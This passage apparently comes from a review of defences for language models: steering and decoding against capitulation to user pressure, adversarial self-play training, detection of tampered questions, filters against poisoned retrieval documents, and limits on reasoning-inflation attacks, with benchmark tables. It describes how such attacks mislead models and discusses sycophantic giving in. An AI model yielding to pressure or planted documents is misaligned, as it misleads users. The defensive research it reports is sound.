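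The same arithmetic reinforces the model's error when the user is right. Suppose the model wrongly favours "prime" for 91, again by 2 points, but "prime" trails by 4 points once the user supplies the factorisation 7 × 13. The combined lead is 1.5 × 2 − 0.5 × (−4) = 5 points, so the probability of the wrong answer rises to 99%. A more convincing correction would raise it further. The formula does not distinguish evidence from pressure, so a separate test is needed to decide when to use it.

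In Au and Noronha's tests on Mistral 7B and Ministral 8B, the method substantially reduced capitulation, especially to general doubt and to arguments against values, but it doubled the computation. It also needs a matching neutral prompt, which PPT-Bench supplies for every item. To get one in a real conversation, a system would have to identify and remove the pressure in a user's message, which is much of the original problem.

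### Activation steering

Activation steering changes the model's internal activity while it writes. Au and Noronha first ran the models on 54 calibration items and recorded the activity at layer 15. They used the judge's grades to separate replies that held their position from replies that capitulated, then averaged the activity in each group and subtracted:

steering vector = average when holding − average when capitulating

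Adding a multiple of this vector during later replies should move the model towards holding its position. This requires access to the model's internals but adds almost no computation to each reply.

Steering clearly reduced capitulation in Mistral 7B. It had a weaker effect on Ministral 8B, and occasionally increased capitulation for some types of argument. One reason may be that the judge counted hedges as partial capitulation, so the vector may partly steer the model towards sounding confident.

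Contrastive decoding and steering together brought capitulation in Mistral 7B close to zero for all four types of argument. But the evaluation had only six items of each type. Even if a model held its position on all six, its true capitulation rate for that type could plausibly be as high as 39%.

Au and Noronha warn that both methods could make a model resist legitimate revision. They saw no systematic sign of this, but PPT-Bench could hardly have revealed it, even with more items, because it starts from positions a model should defend and doesn't follow wrong answers with valid corrections. Shapira and colleagues' result gives some reason to expect such resistance.

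### Training against misleading reasoning

Training changes the model itself, so the operator doesn't have to intervene in every reply. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way to train reasoning models, a program checks whether the final answer is correct and rewards the model if it is. The training problems usually contain no errors, so the model gets little practice at recovering when something in its context is wrong.

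Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, introduced a method called GASP to provide that practice. One model plays two roles:

1. The model solves a problem that it can already solve reliably, and the researchers keep the opening part of a correct trace.
2. In the role of "polluter", the model rewrites the next stretch, about a tenth of the trace, so that it reads naturally but contains a misleading step.
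3. In the role of "agent", it continues from the corrupted trace and gives an answer.
4. The agent earns a reward if the answer is correct, and the polluter earns one if it is wrong. Training then updates the model in both roles.

As the agent improves, the polluter has to find subtler errors. But at first the agent almost never recovers, so it has little to learn from. The training method compares several attempts at the same problem and favours those that score above the group's average. If each attempt had a 1% chance of recovery, all eight attempts in a group would fail 92% of the time and get the same score.

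The researchers showed the model the clean and corrupted passages side by side and had it write a short repair. They then trained it to produce that repair from the corrupted passage alone. Repairs from GPT-5 were less suitable because the smaller model was unlikely to produce similar wording by itself, so each example would teach it less.

Across four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, GASP made the models better at recovering from corrupted steps, diagnosing faulty solutions and revising their own incorrect solutions. It often improved their accuracy on clean problems too. The better revision is encouraging for the trade-off, because a model that had simply learned never to change course would have got worse at it. However, revising its own work is different from accepting a user's correction, and the corruption in training is in the model's trace, not in a user's message.

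*Seirênes* (2026) uses a similar game in which one model writes misleading hints for a problem and also learns to solve the problem despite them. These hints are closer to a wrong answer suggested by a user. If every hint in training is misleading, however, a model could succeed by ignoring them all. Including some true hints would force it to check them.

The same objection applies more strongly to fine-tuning on examples of resisted persuasion. In the method Promptfoo describes, developers collect questions on which a model previously gave in, then train it on replies that identify the persuasive tactic and keep the factual answer. A model could reproduce every example by learning to accuse the user of rhetoric and repeat itself. The training set would therefore need a comparable number of conversations in which the user is right, and the evaluation would need to report separate rates for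 conversations in which the user is right and those in which the user is wrong. Promptfoo gives no results for the method.

### Detecting manipulation from uncertainty

An operator can also try to recognise manipulated input and warn the user, rather than make the model more resistant. *Injecting Falsehoods* (Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2025) studied "man-in-the-middle" attacks, in which something between the user and the model, such as a malicious browser extension, alters the question. On questions that the five models could otherwise answer, adding an instruction to answer wrongly caused wrong answers about 60% of the time, compared with about 47% for a false statement about the subject and 25% for an unrelated statement.

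For each reply, the researchers calculated three measures of uncertainty from the token probabilities. They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, to distinguish altered questions from normal ones. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen altered question higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

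Separate detectors for the three alterations averaged 96%, 87% and 88%. A single detector for all three did worse, but an operator would need that one because they would not know which attack to expect.

The false statement is the closest of the three to the attacks in earlier sections, and it barely changed average uncertainty. On one question set, GPT-4o's average entropy (a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens) was 0.09 normally, 0.12 with a false statement and 0.88 with the instruction. On another, GPT-4o-mini's entropy fell from 0.26 to 0.20 with a false statement. A convincing falsehood can make a model more certain because it supplies an answer. The detector's 87% score must therefore depend on patterns that these averages don't show, and those patterns might not carry over to other models or questions.

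A detector with a good AUC can also raise too many false alarms to be usable. Suppose it catches 90% of altered questions and wrongly flags 10% of normal ones, and one question in 1,000 has been altered. Fewer than 1% of its warnings would be correct.

A warning doesn't change the model's answer, so it doesn't directly make the model more likely to reject corrections. But a valid correction might also raise uncertainty, and a user who saw a warning after every correction would soon start ignoring them. Fastowski and colleagues tested altered questions rather than conversations, so their tests included no corrections. Reasoning models pose a further difficulty because their confidence often stays high whether they are right or wrong.

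### Filtering and cross-checking retrieved documents

Operators of RAG systems can act before a false document reaches the model, or change how the model uses it. Zhang and colleagues tested seven such defences in their 2025 benchmark. The table gives their results on Natural Questions as the percentage of correct answers, followed by the percentage of answers the attacker wanted.

| Defence | What it does | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG-AK | Failed attack |
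|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 27 / 62 | 4 / 88 | 99 / 0 |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the question before searching | 25 / 62 | 4 / 83 | 69 / 30 |
| Perplexity filter | Removes texts with improbable wording | 27 / 60 | 4 / 89 | 96 / 4 |
| Norm filter | Removes texts whose embeddings are unusually long | 27 / 61 | 4 / 89 | 96 / 3 |
| InstructRAG | Has the model explain how the documents support an answer | 39 / 57 | 37 / 62 | 98 / 0 |
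| AstuteRAG | Compares the documents with the model's own knowledge | 39 / 58 | 23 / 69 | 95 / 0 |
| RobustRAG | Gets an answer from each document separately, then combines them | 43 / 31 | 46 / 26 | 84 / 14 |
| TrustRAG | Filters suspicious texts, then checks the rest against the model's knowledge | 68 / 5 | 70 / 4 | 82 / 0 |

The two simple filters did not help against these attacks because they flag statistically unusual text, and false passages written by a language model look ordinary. Having the model explain itself or compare documents with its own knowledge helped somewhat. RobustRAG's consensus method was better at blocking the attacker's answer, even though nearly all the retrieved texts in the PoisonedRAG test were planted. However, about a quarter of its replies to that attack gave neither the correct answer nor the attacker's.

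TrustRAG was clearly the most effective defence. Its accuracy of 68–70% was still below the 82% that the undefended system achieved on the same questions without an attack.

The last column gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy each defence loses when there is no attack, because the undefended system never retrieved the texts from Phantom, an attack meant to cause refusals. TrustRAG lowered accuracy there by 17 points, from 99% to 82%. It raised accuracy by 41 points against PoisonedRAG, so it would improve average accuracy only if attackers targeted more than about 29% of the questions. Against CorruptRAG-AK, the threshold would be about 20%. InstructRAG blocked far fewer attacks but lowered accuracy by only one point without an attack, so it could improve average accuracy even if attacks affected less than a tenth of the questions.

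These thresholds are approximate because the Phantom test used a different set of 100 questions, and a difference of one or two points could be chance. The thresholds also give every error equal weight, whereas a hospital might reasonably accept many ordinary mistakes to avoid a few chosen by an attacker.

The best defence also depends on the attack. InstructRAG and AstuteRAG nearly eliminated refusals caused by planted documents, cutting one attack's success rate from 87% to 1% or less. Another such attack still succeeded 53% of the time against RobustRAG.

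Some design choices help and have few drawbacks. Zhang and colleagues found that comparing embeddings by the angle between them (cosine similarity) was safer than comparing them by dot product, which also depends on their length and so gives an attacker more to exploit. Systems that search only when the model seems to need information were also more resistant, because they retrieved fewer planted texts.

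A model that is open to correction should accept a true document that contradicts its memory. AstuteRAG and TrustRAG both consult that memory, and Natural Questions suits them because it consists largely of facts that models may have learned in training. If a company replaced its chief executive last week, this check could favour the old name over an accurate report. A filter that treats clusters of similar texts as suspicious might also discard several honest reports of the same event. The results in the table don't test either case. Questions about facts that changed after a model's training would show how much useful information each defence discards.

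### Limiting wasted reasoning

The contradictory passages in *CODE* prolong a model's reasoning, so the obvious defence is to limit how long the model reasons. *CODE* tests three instructions for doing this: a request to be concise, a limit of five words for each reasoning step, and a stated token budget. It also tests a filter modelled on TrustRAG. The table shows token amplification on the HotpotQA questions.

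| Model | No defence | Concise | Five-word steps | Token budget | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.79× | 8.55× | 8.45× | 14.63× | 5.30× |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6.92× | 4.52× | 4.40× | 5.55× | 3.97× |
| Qwen-Plus | 24.72× | 3.30× | 2.94× | 3.50× | 3.95× |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.41× | 5.41× | 5.37× | 7.76× | 8.42× |
| GPT-5.1 | 7.55× | 3.43× | 3.85× | 2.13× | 4.09× |

Every defence reduced the extra reasoning, and a two-word request for brevity often worked about as well as any other. The models still used at least twice as many tokens as without the attack. Most planted passages got past the filter.

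The length limits had mixed effects on accuracy. DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy rose from 72% under attack to 81% with each of the three instructions, while Gemini's fell from 62% to 52% with a token budget. The filter lowered accuracy in all five models, by 1 to 11 points, but this isn't necessarily a fault. *CODE*'s passages contain the correct number, so removing them removes the answer. Accuracy with the filter was still higher than without any attack.

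A hard limit in software would cap token use more reliably than a request, but it could cut off a model before it reached an answer. Shorter reasoning may also weaken other protections. Qwen3-32B abandoned far more of its correct answers with reasoning off, and the small models in Lee's experiment corrected more of their mistakes when they had room for longer replies. An operator who limits reasoning to save money could therefore make a model more likely to give in to users and less able to fix its own errors. *CODE*'s tests measured only token use and accuracy on the attacked questions, so they would not have detected either problem.
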